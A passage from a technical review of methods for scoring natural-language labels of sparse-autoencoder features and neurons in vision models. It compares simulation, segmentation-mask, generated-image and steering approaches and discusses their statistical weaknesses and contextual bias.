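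The main problem is that the study contained no bad label from Gemma on which to test the score, because Gemma and most of the participants identified both features correctly. More participants would not solve this. To show that the score follows label quality, a study would need many features, some with good labels and some with poor ones, and separate judgments of which are which. This study supports a narrower conclusion that, for two features with obvious meanings, a language model working from captions predicted activations at least as well as people who saw the pictures.

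### Comparing a mask with an activation map

Captions on a 4 by 4 grid record location only coarsely. Another form of simulation uses a segmentation model, which marks the region of an image that a phrase describes. The marked region, or mask, serves as the prediction. If the label is "lamp", the feature should be active on the patches that show a lamp and inactive elsewhere.

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model, Grounded SAM 2, as the simulator for neurons of LLaVA 1.5 because they found that GPT-4o could not locate objects well enough. The simulator assigns 1 to the patches inside the mask and 0 to the rest, and the score is the correlation between these values and the neuron's real activations. They tested 800 neurons that respond mainly to images. GPT-4o wrote each label from five of the neuron's top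 20 images, and they tested the label on five others from the same 20.

The mean score was 0.160 when GPT-4o wrote the labels from the images that activated each neuron most strongly, and 0.140 when it used five random images. GPT-4o could still see where the neuron was active in the random images, so they provided some evidence, but one would expect the strongest images to give a larger gain. Either they hardly improved the labels, or the masks were too crude to show the improvement.

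Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, apply masks to SAE features and replace the correlation with IoU:

score = (1/5) × Σ |A(x) ∩ S(x)| / |A(x) ∪ S(x)|

The sum runs over the five test images x that activate the feature most strongly. A(x) is the set of patches where the feature is above zero, and S(x) is the set that the segmentation model marks for the label. In the middle layers of two encoders, all the labelling methods compared had mean scores between 0.20 and 0.23, even though a test with generated images clearly separated them.

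Low values like these do not necessarily mean the labels are wrong. Suppose a feature is active on 40 patches of a dog's face and the whole dog covers 160 patches. The label "dog" is true of the image, but its IoU is 40/160 = 0.25. A label such as "blurred background" has no definite shape for the segmentation model to outline. And if the label names a bird species that the segmentation model cannot distinguish from others, the mask will cover any bird. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, reject mask overlap and CLIP similarity for fine-grained categories for these reasons.

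### Images that the score never uses

Both mask studies average only over top-activating images, which leaves out evidence that a label is too broad. Suppose a feature responds to watermarks and is active on 50 images. The label "text" fits those 50 images, but it also fits 4,000 others on which the feature is inactive. If the watermark is the only text in the five images that activate the feature most, the segmentation model marks the same patches for "text" as for "watermark", and both labels get the same score.

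On each of the other 4,000 images, A(x) is empty and S(x) is not, so the IoU is 0. Averaged over all images where either the label or the activation holds, and assuming an IoU of 0.6 on all 50 active images, "watermark" keeps its 0.6 while "text" gets

(50 × 0.6 + 4,000 × 0) / 4,050 = 0.007

The score on the top five images would be the same whether "text" were true of 40,000 other images or of none. A mask can penalise a label that covers too much of a top image, as "photograph" would, but not one that applies to too many images.

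Adding random images, as Chiaburu and colleagues do, is an improvement in theory, but top-and-random sampling failed the sanity tests, and five random images are very few. In the earlier example of a feature active on 50 of 50,000 images, 25 random images had about a 62% chance of missing every case where the broad label is wrong, and five have a 91% chance. Even if one of the five is such a case, the correlation over the ten images only falls from 1 to 0.82 (treating each image as either active or inactive), compared with 0.22 over the full set.

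This weakness probably affects Chiaburu and colleagues' results less, because the features they selected are active in many images and the random half of the sample contains some activity. It would matter much more for the rare, specific features that people usually hope to find with an SAE.

It would help to draw the inactive images from those that resemble the active ones, as Gu and colleagues do. They show a vision-language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, two new images that the encoder represents similarly but that differ strongly in the feature's activation, and have it use the label to pick the one that activates the feature more. If the label is true of both images, the model can only guess, so broad labels score lower.

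With text labels written by the same model, accuracy ranged from 59% to 74%, depending on the encoder and the image collection, compared with 50% for guessing. If the model was right whenever the label was enough to decide a pair and guessed otherwise, the labels were enough for about 18% of pairs at the lowest accuracy and 48% at the highest. All of these features were rare, each active on at most 0.1% of images.

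### Finding the cause of a low score

A low simulation score may mean that the label is poor, that the captioner failed to mention what the feature responds to, that the simulator misapplied a good label, or that the feature follows no rule that fits into a sentence. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that errors add up across these steps and that a low score is therefore not clear evidence against the features. In their experiments with different language models, using the same SAE and bird photographs, the mean score ranged from 0.20 with the smallest version of Gemma to 0.35 with one of the larger ones. Since the same model wrote the labels and simulated the activations, it is unclear which of the two tasks the small model did badly.

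Changing one link at a time can separate the causes. Testing the captioner means keeping the label but predicting activations from the images instead of their captions, which Chiaburu and colleagues say the latest vision-language models could do. A caption limited to texture, shapes and colours may describe a watermark as "thin grey lines", and no simulator can recover the watermark from that description.

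The simulator should be tested on a case where the label is known to be right. One could treat the annotated outlines of water in a set of photographs as the activations of an artificial feature, and give the simulator the label "water". If it scores 0.5, a real water feature can score at most about 0.5 with this simulator, and 0.43 would look fairly good. Human predictions from the same label would serve a similar purpose. The user study doesn't provide these, because each participant worked from their own description, so the label and the predictor changed together.

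The label should be compared with other labels using the same captions, simulator and images. A label taken from a random feature shows how much of the score any plausible label would get, and one written by a careful person shows how much the label could improve.

The feature is the hardest part to test, because researchers can't replace it and keep its label. They can, however, run other units through the same procedure. Chiaburu and colleagues compared SAE features with the neurons of DINOv2's final layer and found mean scores of 0.35 for the features and 0.28 for the neurons. The comparison fails in earlier layers. At one of them, 181 neurons dropped out because their real and predicted values were all zero.

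Bills and colleagues also searched for directions in GPT-2 XL that would score well. According to Atkinson and Feucht, these directions averaged 0.718 on the mixture of top and random texts, while neurons in the same layer averaged 0.147. Both were labelled and simulated in the same way, so much of the neurons' low score came from the neurons themselves rather than the procedure. But the search maximised the reported score, so the directions may have scored well partly by exploiting any weaknesses in it.

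Gu and colleagues use a more direct control by leaving out the label. Their model predicts once from the label and once from the images that activate the feature most strongly, with the active regions marked. A third version adds images with low activation. The table shows the share of correct choices for DINOv3 features.

| Evidence given to the model | NABirds | CUB birds | Cars | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
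| Text label | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |

On birds and cars, accuracy is between 3 and 6 percentage points lower with the labels than with the top images, so the labels leave out something useful in those images. On ImageNet, the labels do almost as well as the images. Adding low-activation images raises accuracy by about 6 more points on birds and cars, which supports showing such images to labellers too. Even with all the images, the model still picks the wrong one in more than a fifth of the pairs. Rewriting the label would not fix these errors, because they occur even when no label is used. They must come from the model's ability to compare the images, the choice of examples, or the feature itself.

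## Scoring a label with generated and retrieved images

Simulation scoring starts from existing images and predicts how strongly a feature responds to each. Another way to score a label is to generate new images that fit it with a text-to-image model, or retrieve them from a collection of photographs, and measure whether they activate the feature. If a feature labelled "text" stays at zero on most new pictures of text, the label is wrong or too broad, even if it fits the top-activating images well.

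### How CoSy works

CoSy, short for Concept Synthesis, is a scoring method that Kopf and colleagues built on generated images. It has three steps:

1. A text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), makes 50 images from the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label.
2. The network under study processes these images and a control set of natural photographs. The software records the neuron's activation on each image, averaged over positions. The control set is usually the separate validation set that accompanies the network's training data, such as ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.
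3. Two formulas compare the activations:

AUC = (number of pairs in which the generated image has the higher activation) / (n × m)

MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on control images) / (SD on control images)

Here n is the number of control images and m is the number of generated images. The AUC is computed over every pair of one generated and one control image. It is the label-positive AUROC with the generated images as positives, so a random label should score about 0.5. Unlike the version defined earlier, this MAD divides by the standard deviation.

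Both formulas suit neurons better than SAE features. The AUC gives no credit for ties, which are rare for neurons but common for a feature that is zero on most images. If all 50 generated images leave such a feature at zero, the AUC is 0 instead of about 0.5. The MAD can be high even when few of a label's generated images activate the feature. Suppose a feature activates at 1 on 50 of 50,000 control images and is 0 on the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 0.032. If only 5% of a label's generated images activate the feature, also at 1, the label gets a MAD of 1.55. This is close to the 1.67 that the best method averaged on one of the networks in Kopf and colleagues' benchmark.

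### Correct names against random ones

To check CoSy, Kopf and colleagues used output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, where the correct label for each neuron is its class name. Averaged across 50 neurons per classifier, the AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for the correct names and between 0.44 and 0.49 for randomly chosen class names. Average MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for the correct names and close to zero for the random ones. Leaving photographs of the correct class out of the control set made little difference. Changing the image generator's random seed hardly affected the AUC, which had an average standard deviation of 0.0007 across ten seeds and six classes.

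The checks compared labels with random class names, which are easy to outscore, and included no near misses. For a neuron that detects coffee mugs, "cup" or "kitchenware" would be a much harder test than "submarine". The scores of random names varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.23. A random name one standard deviation above average would score about 0.7, so an AUC of 0.7 is weak evidence for any single label.

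### The 2024 benchmark

Kopf and colleagues then compared MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, both discussed earlier, with a third labelling method, INVERT, on neurons without known labels. INVERT needs a data set with annotated concepts. For each concept, it uses AUROC to measure how well the neuron's activations separate images with the concept from images without it, and it picks the concept with the highest AUROC. INVERT can join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, but the benchmark limited it to one concept per label.

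The table shows the average AUC for 50 neurons in a late layer of each network. DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2, and Places365 is a collection of scene photographs.

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
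| DINO, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has the best or joint best AUC on five of the six networks. However, it chooses its labels by maximising an AUROC, and Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour it. Several of these researchers also helped to develop INVERT. CLIP-Dissect ranks first by MAD on every network except the vision transformer.

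MILAN's labels scored little better than chance. They included "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", which are hard for an image generator to depict, so some of the low scores may be due to the generator. But people who saw only top-activating images had rated MILAN's labels almost as highly as CLIP-Dissect's. Vague labels would explain both results, since they fit almost any set of top images but also fit many images that don't activate the neuron.

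Kopf and colleagues do not report how many individual labels did no better than random ones, but their averages and standard deviations limit how many there could be. For CLIP-Dissect, the standard deviation was 0.08 on the ImageNet ResNet-50, so at most one of the 50 labels can have scored 0.5 or less. It was 0.19 on the vision transformer, so up to a third of the labels could have scored that low. MILAN's labels for the ImageNet ResNet-50 averaged 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.23, which is about what random class names scored in the sanity checks.

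Kopf and colleagues added a fourth method, FALCON, when they compared layers of a ResNet-18. FALCON crops the top-activating images to their most active regions, uses CLIP to find matching captions in a very large collection, and discards concepts that also match images with low activation. Despite using these contrasting images, FALCON had an AUC of about 0.5, like MILAN. The test was somewhat unfair, because FALCON normally leaves most neurons unlabeled. It labeled only 27 in the three layers where it could run, so the researchers switched off its thresholds to obtain a random sample. But even on those 27 neurons, FALCON scored below INVERT and CLIP-Dissect.

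Scores for all four methods tended to be lower in early layers. Many neurons there detect simple patterns, which the methods often labelled as complex objects.

### Results since 2024

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method that searches directly for labels whose generated images activate the neuron. It starts from a list of ImageNet class names, each with a score. Given this list, a language model proposes a new label, SDXL generates five images of it, and the label's score is the neuron's average activation on those images. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the best labels, and the method selects the label with the highest score. For one neuron, the starting list included "pool table" (0.88) and "dumbbell" (0.72), and the third round produced "weightlifting" (1.46).

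LINE was compared with three other methods on 100 neurons from each of six networks. Besides CoSy's two scores, the comparison used the correlation between a neuron's activations on natural photographs and SigLIP's similarity score for each photograph and the label.

| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
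| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

CLIP-Dissect scored lower in Zaigrajew and colleagues' study than in Kopf and colleagues' 2024 study, for example 0.87 instead of 0.95 on the ImageNet ResNet-50. One reason is that Kopf and colleagues had added the data sets' class names to CLIP-Dissect's vocabulary, and Zaigrajew and colleagues removed them. The two studies also sampled different neurons.

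Describe-and-Dissect ranked last by AUC but second by correlation, and it had the highest correlation on both networks trained on Places365. A bug in its code lowered its scores on the two transformers. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the rest of its low AUC to cropped images, which they say lead to overly broad labels such as "various perched creatures". A broad label gets a lower AUC when many of the images generated from it don't activate the neuron, but it may still match the neuron's activations across a whole image collection better than a narrow label does. Among LINE's labels, AUC and MAD correlated only weakly with the correlation score.

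The correlations are also tiny: a value of 0.047 corresponds to about 0.2% of the variance in a neuron's activations, even though the labels have an average AUC of 0.95. SigLIP's errors must account for some of this gap, but it is far too large for a high AUC to count as proof that a label describes the neuron.

These results all concern neurons. Testing a whole SAE this way would be slow, since Kopf and colleagues needed about 12 minutes on three graphics processors to make the images for three labels. At that rate, 30,000 features would take about 83 days. Ferrando and colleagues do use generated images for SAE features, alongside their mask-based score. Gu and colleagues use natural photographs instead. For every combination of encoder and data set, they test 1,000 features with five image pairs each.

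### Searching for photographs that fit the label

A test that starts from the label can also use natural photographs instead of generated images. The scorer searches for the label in a collection that the labeller has not seen and measures the share of retrieved photographs that activate the feature. This share estimates precision as Oikarinen and colleagues define it.

Suppose a feature is active on one image in 1,000. A search for "watermark" returns 100 images, and 60 of them activate the feature. A search for "product photo" also returns 100 images, but only 4 activate it. Both labels do much better than chance, by factors of 600 and 40. But 96 of the 100 product photos don't activate the feature, so the percentage of images that activate it is more informative than the comparison with chance.

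The search can return images that don't fit the label. If the collection contains only 30 weathervanes, the first 100 hits for "weathervane" include at least 70 other things, and even a perfect label may score no more than 30%. If CLIP runs the search, written text and ambiguous words can mislead it here too. A person or another model therefore has to confirm that the hits fit the label. The first hits also tend to be the most typical examples, so a sample from further down the ranking is a better test of a broad label.

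Scoring also requires a threshold for how strongly an image must activate the feature to count as a success. For language models, *SAGE* (2025) generates sentences from a label and counts a sentence as a success if its highest activation is more than half of the maximum in the feature's top ten examples. The same rule would work for images, and it is stricter than counting any activation above zero.

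### Comparing the label with the top images in CLIP

A cheaper score needs no new images. Ferrando and colleagues define it as the average CLIP similarity between the label and the k images that activate the feature most, each masked to show only the active region:

CLIP score(t) = (1/k) × Σ cos(T(t), I(x))

T(t) is the text vector of label t, and I(x) is the image vector of masked image x.

Scoring a label with CLIP is circular when CLIP was also used to choose it. Dreyer and colleagues' labeller picks the word closest to the average vector of the top images. If the image vectors have length 1, the average of their similarities to a word equals the similarity of their average to that word, multiplied by a number that is the same for every word. So without masks, and with the same images and the same CLIP model, the chosen word always has the highest CLIP score in the vocabulary. In the earlier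 weathervane example, "rooster" would again score higher than "steeple", which would only confirm that the labeller made no arithmetic error.

Masking, new images or a different CLIP model would remove this exact match, but two CLIP models can make the same errors. A comparison between methods would also favour those that use CLIP, even where CLIP is wrong. Like other scores based only on top-activating images, this one leaves out every image on which the feature is inactive.

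LINE has a milder version of the problem because it chooses labels with the same generator that CoSy uses to score them. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE's generator to FLUX and kept SDXL for scoring, the average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, still well above the other methods. The correlation with SigLIP's scores, which involves no generated images, hardly changed.

### Labels that pass by naming one trigger

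Tests with generated and retrieved images show whether the label's content activates the feature, but they don't reveal what else may also activate it. For one neuron in an ImageNet ResNet-50, LINE chose "terrapin", INVERT "turtle" and CLIP-Dissect "python", and each label had an AUC of 0.99. Each label may correctly describe part of what the neuron responds to, but someone who saw only one of them and its score would have no reason to suspect the others. For a single neuron in a ResNet-18, "tank", "furnished" and "bear" scored 1.00, 0.97 and 0.96.

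This is partly because generated images only have to activate the neuron more strongly than typical control images do. If every generated image ranked above exactly 95% of the 50,000 control images, the AUC would be 0.95, even though 2,500 control images would activate the neuron more strongly.

Oikarinen and colleagues explain why a different formula would not solve this. CoSy treats all control images as negatives, including those that show what the label names, so a photograph of a python counts against the label "python" if it activates the neuron. Metrics that penalise missed activations, such as IoU, would therefore give correct labels lower scores. AUC and MAD are less affected by the missing annotations, but they also fail to detect labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on natural ones, then combining the two.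 Huang and colleagues did this to compute F1 scores for language-model neurons.

Another result from LINE fits this explanation. When Zaigrajew and colleagues combined the three best labels for each neuron into one, the average correlation rose from 0.047 to 0.072, while the AUC rose only from 0.95 to 0.96. The extra labels seem to cover activations that the single label missed, but the AUC was already close to 1 and had little room to rise.

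A label that is too broad should score worse, because the generator draws things that don't activate the feature. This depends on the generator drawing varied images. Kopf and colleagues generated images for "ladybug", "pug" and every broader WordNet category above them, up to "entity", and found no link between how general a word was and how varied its images were, though they started from only two words. If a generator mostly draws "animal" as a dog, then "animal" will look like a good label for a dog feature. A wide sample of retrieved photographs would test broad labels better.

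### Errors of the image generator

The generator sometimes leaves out what the label names or draws it badly, and a low score is then weak evidence against the label. Omissions are most common with abstract labels, such as "white objects" or LINE's "weighted axis". Zaigrajew and colleagues varied the camera angle and lighting in their prompts to get more diverse images, but for abstract labels the images often reflected these instructions more than the label. They also expect trouble with medical and satellite images, which general-purpose generators may draw badly.

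Kopf and colleagues checked their generated images by measuring their CLIP similarity to natural photographs of the same class. For ImageNet classes, images from the best prompt averaged 0.72, while those from "a painting of" averaged 0.64. This check can identify a bad prompt but probably not a single missing attribute, since a picture of a dog is similar to other pictures of dogs even without the collar that the label mentions. A vision-language model can judge each image instead. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), which is about the blind spots of such judges, includes a prompt for rating how well an image matches its description from 1 to 5. The rating also covers visual quality, so asking a separate yes-or-no question about each part of the label would be safer.

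Generated images can also inflate a label's score by including things the label doesn't name. If a feature responds to snow but is labeled "skier", the label will score well because the generator will put most skiers on snow. Random control images would not expose the mistake, because few of them show snow. Removing the skier from each image would expose it, because the feature would stay active. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to make such edits to natural photographs. Activations fell to nearly zero when the model removed a volcano or a steam train that the label named. In other cases, the model left the object in place or altered something else, and changes in image resolution may have artificially lowered some activations. Another option is to assemble images from known parts. Klotz and colleagues describe a benchmark that uses collages of distinct objects to test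 whether each kind of object has an SAE feature that activates when it is present.

Kopf and colleagues found no sign that the style of generated images also lowers activations in the output neurons of four classifiers. Generated images activated these neurons slightly more than natural photographs of the same class, and the difference was small compared with the variation between classes. Features in other layers may be more sensitive to style. The choice of generator can also affect activations. In LINE, the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 led to significantly lower activations than SDXL, while FLUX made no significant difference.

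For some features, the style of generated images could raise the score instead. If one of the clipart or game-rendering features that Dreyer and colleagues found responds to their glossy look, almost any label for it will have an AUC near 1 when the control images are photographs. Control images generated from the labels of other features would reveal this, because they would activate the feature as strongly as images generated from its own label.

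## Labels that name the wrong part of the image

Photographs of branches often include a bird. If the five images that activate a feature most strongly all show a bird on a branch, a labeller can't tell from them whether the feature responds to the bird or the branch. Ferrando and colleagues found a label that seems to name the wrong one. A vision-language model, working from the top images, labelled one SAE feature "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". A method that uses no photographs labelled the same feature "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries", and a combination of the two methods gave "Flowering tree branch". Ferrando and colleagues think the feature responds to the branches, and they call this kind of mistake contextual bias.

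The first label is partly right, because it includes the branch. Its precision is probably high, since a picture of a bird on a branch contains a branch and should activate the feature. Its recall is low, since many branches have no bird on them. The label "bird" alone would have low precision and low recall.

In an older sense, used in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2020), contextual bias is a classifier's learned reliance on whatever usually appears next to an object. Such a classifier may miss a microwave outdoors, or report a refrigerator in a kitchen that contains only a microwave. In Ferrando and colleagues' sense, the error is in the labeller, and the model under study may be working well. The two are connected in practice because people often read labels to find classifiers with the older kind of bias.

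Those classifiers rely on spurious cues, such as the ones collected in *Salient ImageNet* (2021). *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) describes how the researchers identified them. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five neurons that best predicted the class. Crowd workers looked at five top images for each neuron, with heatmaps, and decided whether the highlighted attribute belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most workers chose a separate object or the background, the neuron counted as spurious. The decision therefore depends entirely on which part of the image people think the neuron responds to.

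*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) gives examples of spurious features in ImageNet classifiers, such as hands for the class "king snake" and trees or bushes for "groom". A labeller with contextual bias could easily label the groom feature "man in a suit outdoors", which sounds like a sensible way to detect grooms. *ConceptScope* (2025) sorts SAE features into target, context and bias concepts for each class, by how relevant their meaning is to the class and how often they occur in its images. If someone sorted features by their labels, "bird perched on a branch" would probably count as a target concept for a class of birds, and nobody would think to test the classifier on birds without branches.

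### Describing a blank image

Ferrando and colleagues studied the image encoders of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on a middle layer of each encoder, using ImageNet, and allowed 25 active features per patch. Gemma 3's encoder, a version of SigLIP, stayed frozen while the language model was trained to use it, whereas InternVL3's encoder continued training along with its language model. Each vision-language model labelled its own encoder's features in three ways.

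The first way gives the model the five top images, either with masks that hide every patch where the feature is inactive or with heatmaps that leave the whole picture visible and colour the active patches green.

The second way is steering. The encoder processes a plain white image, and at the layer where the SAE works, the software adds the feature's direction to the vector at every position:

h_p(x₀) ← h_p(x₀) + α d_k, for every position p

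Here x₀ is the white image, h_p(x₀) is its vector at position p, d_k is the direction of feature k, and α is the strength of the change, which the researchers chose using 500 validation features. The rest of the encoder processes the changed vectors and passes the result to the language model, which has to describe the highlighted element in one sentence. A white image contains no bird, so any bird in the label must come from the direction or from the language model's own tendencies. Black images and random noise gave similar results. Steering also needs no probing set, whereas finding top images requires running thousands of photographs through the encoder.

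The third way is to make the same addition while the encoder processes the top five images. The language model then describes real photographs in which the feature is artificially strong everywhere.

The table compares the methods on Gemma 3's middle layer using four scores: the mask overlap (IoU) and CLIP similarity described earlier, the average activation on images generated from the label, and the AUROC with these images as positives and random ImageNet photographs as negatives.

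| Evidence for the label | IoU | AUROC | Activation on generated images | CLIP similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.186 |
| Top images, masks | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.190 |
| Top images, heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.187 |
| Both, masks | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.193 |
| Both, heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.505 | 0.189 |

Steering alone has the lowest AUROC, and combining it with top images gives a higher AUROC than top images alone, with either display. The same is true of InternVL3, where the AUROC is 0.66 for steering, 0.77 or 0.78 for top images and 0.82 or 0.83 for the combination. At a later layer of Gemma 3's encoder, the AUROC is 0.77 for steering and 0.91 for the combination with heatmaps. But steering alone has the highest IoU at that layer, and it also has a higher IoU than the combination with heatmaps at both middle layers.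 Ferrando and colleagues' claim that the combination gives the best labels on every score is therefore not quite right.

### Steering in random directions

A language model can describe anything fluently, so Ferrando and colleagues checked whether the labels depend on the feature's direction at all. For 1,000 features of the Gemma 3 SAE, they repeated the procedure twice, once with a random direction of the same length and once with the direction of another randomly chosen feature. They then scored the resulting labels as if they belonged to the original feature.

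| Direction used for steering | IoU | AUROC | Activation on generated images | CLIP similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The feature's own | 0.204 | 0.691 | 0.353 | 0.186 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.439 | 0.008 | 0.179 |
| Another feature's | 0.138 | 0.448 | 0.008 | 0.161 |

With the wrong direction, the AUROC drops below 0.5 and the activation almost disappears. So steering labels do contain information about the particular feature.

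The controls also help in judging the scores. A label from a random direction keeps 96% of the CLIP similarity and 73% of the IoU, so a difference of 0.002 in CLIP similarity between two labelling methods means very little. The scores also changed little when Gu and colleagues gave the labeller four different selections of evidence for 200 features of bird photographs. CLIP similarity stayed between 0.202 and 0.204, and IoU between 0.232 and 0.248.

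Ferrando and colleagues also gave three sizes of Gemma 3 the white image without steering. The two smaller models described white space, but the largest, with 27 billion parameters, described a stylised bird in flight. That model labelled the features, and its steering labels score better than those of the smaller models. But if a direction has no effect on the model, it may still return a confident label, quite possibly one describing a bird.

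### Masks against heatmaps

To measure contextual bias, Ferrando and colleagues took the 300 features whose steering and top-image labels differed most in IoU. Gemma 3 27B sorted each label into "background", "animal" or "other". The table shows how many features had a steering label about the background and a top-image label about an animal.

| Evidence for the label | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
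| Top images, masks | 23 (7.7%) | 19 (6.3%) |
| Top images, heatmaps | 125 (47.7%) | 125 (41.7%) |
| Both, masks | 12 (4.0%) | 13 (4.3%) |
| Both, heatmaps | 116 (38.6%) | 117 (39.0%) |

The Gemma 3 figures for heatmaps contain a misprint. They are given as 125 of 300 features and 47.7%, but 125 of 300 is 41.7%, and 47.7% would be 143 features. The share is above 40% in either case.

These percentages don't estimate how common contextual bias is, because they come from the 300 features on which the two methods disagree most, out of 7,690 in the Gemma 3 SAE that are ever active. The 125 cases are 1.6% of those 7,690, and nobody has counted the cases among the features outside the 300. The study also reports zero errors for steering, but this is true by definition, since the steering label determines which features count as background.

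A mask hides everything outside the active patches, so the labeller can't name a bird that sits there. A heatmap leaves the whole image visible, and the labeller often describes the bird even when the green overlay is on the branches. About 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are animals, so many of the images contain one.

Masks also hide context that can help identify what a patch shows. A few brown patches on their own could be bark, fur or rope, and the surrounding picture would show which. This may be why masks lower Gemma 3's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.72. They change InternVL3's by less than 0.01.

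Heatmaps may also have a higher AUROC because their labels include more context. Images generated from "bird perched on a branch" contain what activates the feature, just as images generated from "skier" contain the snow that activates another feature, so the label scores well despite its low recall. IoU, which depends on location, favours masks in every comparison of the two displays. Someone who chose between masks and heatmaps by AUROC alone could therefore pick the display that scores better but produces more contextual bias.

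Gu and colleagues compared two ways of marking the active patches of example images, both of which leave the picture visible, using 1,000 pairs of bird photographs from their prediction test. The model chose correctly in 70.6% of pairs when a coloured overlay marked the patches and in 67.0% when outlines did. However, they had first removed features with more than 20% of their activation on the background, which excludes most of the features at risk of contextual bias.

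Ferrando and colleagues also used their scores to select labels for a map of the Gemma 3 features. For each feature, they ranked the three methods' labels on each of the four scores and chose the label with the best total rank. They then dropped every feature whose chosen label had an IoU below 0.2 or an average activation below 0.3 on generated images. About 5,000 of the 7,690 live features (65%) remained.

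This does not mean that 65% of the labels are correct. An IoU of 0.2 is about average for every method in the study, and even labels from random directions get 0.15. The activation threshold is absolute, so a feature that is never very active may fail it even with a perfect label. The label "bird perched on a branch" could pass both tests if the segmentation model marks the branch along with the bird.

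### Where a feature is active and what activates it

Masks and heatmaps both rest on the assumption that the cause of an activation lies in the patch where the feature is active. In a vision transformer, this need not be true. Each attention layer updates every patch vector using all the others. Leaving out some details, the update is

h_p ← h_p + Σ_q a_pq V h_q

where V is a learned matrix and the weights a_pq, which add up to 1 over all positions q, determine how much patch p takes from patch q. After twenty such layers, the vector for a patch of bare floor can contain information about a face on the other side of the picture.

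Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature they named "Despair", which is active only when a picture contains both spilled pills and a frowning face. In one picture, its most active patch lies on the floor in the background, so a labeller working with masks would see a piece of floor.

Their method, CaFE, traces a feature's activation back to the input image. It starts from the activation at one position and distributes it backwards through the SAE encoder and the transformer, layer by layer, giving each input a share according to how much it contributed. The rules for attention layers come from an existing technique called AttnLRP. This gives every patch of the original image a score, and the high-scoring patches are the ones that produced the activation. Han and colleagues call this map the effective receptive field.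 For the "Despair" feature, it highlights the pills.

The maps were evaluated with insertion tests on a CLIP encoder with an SAE for each layer. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds patches of the original, most important first, while recording how quickly the feature's activation returns. Adding patches in the order AttnLRP ranked them restored the activation much faster than ranking them by how active the feature was at each patch. AttnLRP also did better than three other ways of tracing contributions. The results appear only in a chart, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. Tracing gave a modest improvement even for features that are active in the right place.

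A mostly blank image is an unusual input, so activations on it may differ from those on real photographs. Still, if a few patches can restore the activation on their own, they are better evidence for a label than the patches a heatmap would highlight. Han and colleagues did not test whether a labeller writes better labels when it sees the traced patches. Tracing also requires a forward and a backward pass for every activation.

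Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches did not match the traced region. They found very few before layer 9, all of them active on the CLS token, which does not correspond to any location in the image. The share rose in later layers to a peak of about 14% at layer 22. With only 100 features per layer, the uncertainty range for that figure is roughly 8% to 22%, and the researchers acknowledge that the judgements are subjective. The mismatched features tend to be abstract, such as "three" or "knight in armour".

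Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, describe an even more awkward kind of feature in DINOv2. They trained an SAE with 32,000 features and looked at which ones mattered most for recognising ImageNet classes. For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important features was active almost everywhere except on the animal. These "Elsewhere" features stop firing when the animal is removed from the picture, so they aren't simply background detectors. Fel and colleagues warn that a heatmap of such a feature may make the classifier appear to rely on the background when it doesn't.

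A mask is a particularly bad way to display an "Elsewhere" feature because it hides the rabbit, which the activation depends on, and shows the labeller only grass. The label "grass" would then have a high IoU because the feature is active on the grass. An auditor would wrongly report that the model uses grass as a spurious cue.

This also affects the count of background features with animal labels. Ferrando and colleagues treat a steering label as correct when it describes the background and has a high IoU. But if some of those features are like the "Elsewhere" features, the animal label is more accurate. Ferrando and colleagues did not use DINOv2, but Gu and colleagues report a similar feature in DINOv3, and Han and colleagues' results come from CLIP. So the 125 may include some features that are better described by the labels from their top images.

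DINOv2 also has hundreds of features that no mask or heatmap can show. They are active only on register tokens, a few extra vectors that the encoder processes alongside the patches and that belong to no part of the image. Masking every patch where such a feature is inactive would therefore hide the whole image. Fel and colleagues found that these features respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur and lens effects.

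New images can distinguish these possibilities, because different changes to the image affect the activation in each case, even when the heatmaps look alike. The table shows the expected results for the branch example.

| What the feature does | Bird on a branch | Branch without a bird | Bird on a lawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responds to branches | active | active | inactive |
| Responds to birds | active | inactive | active |
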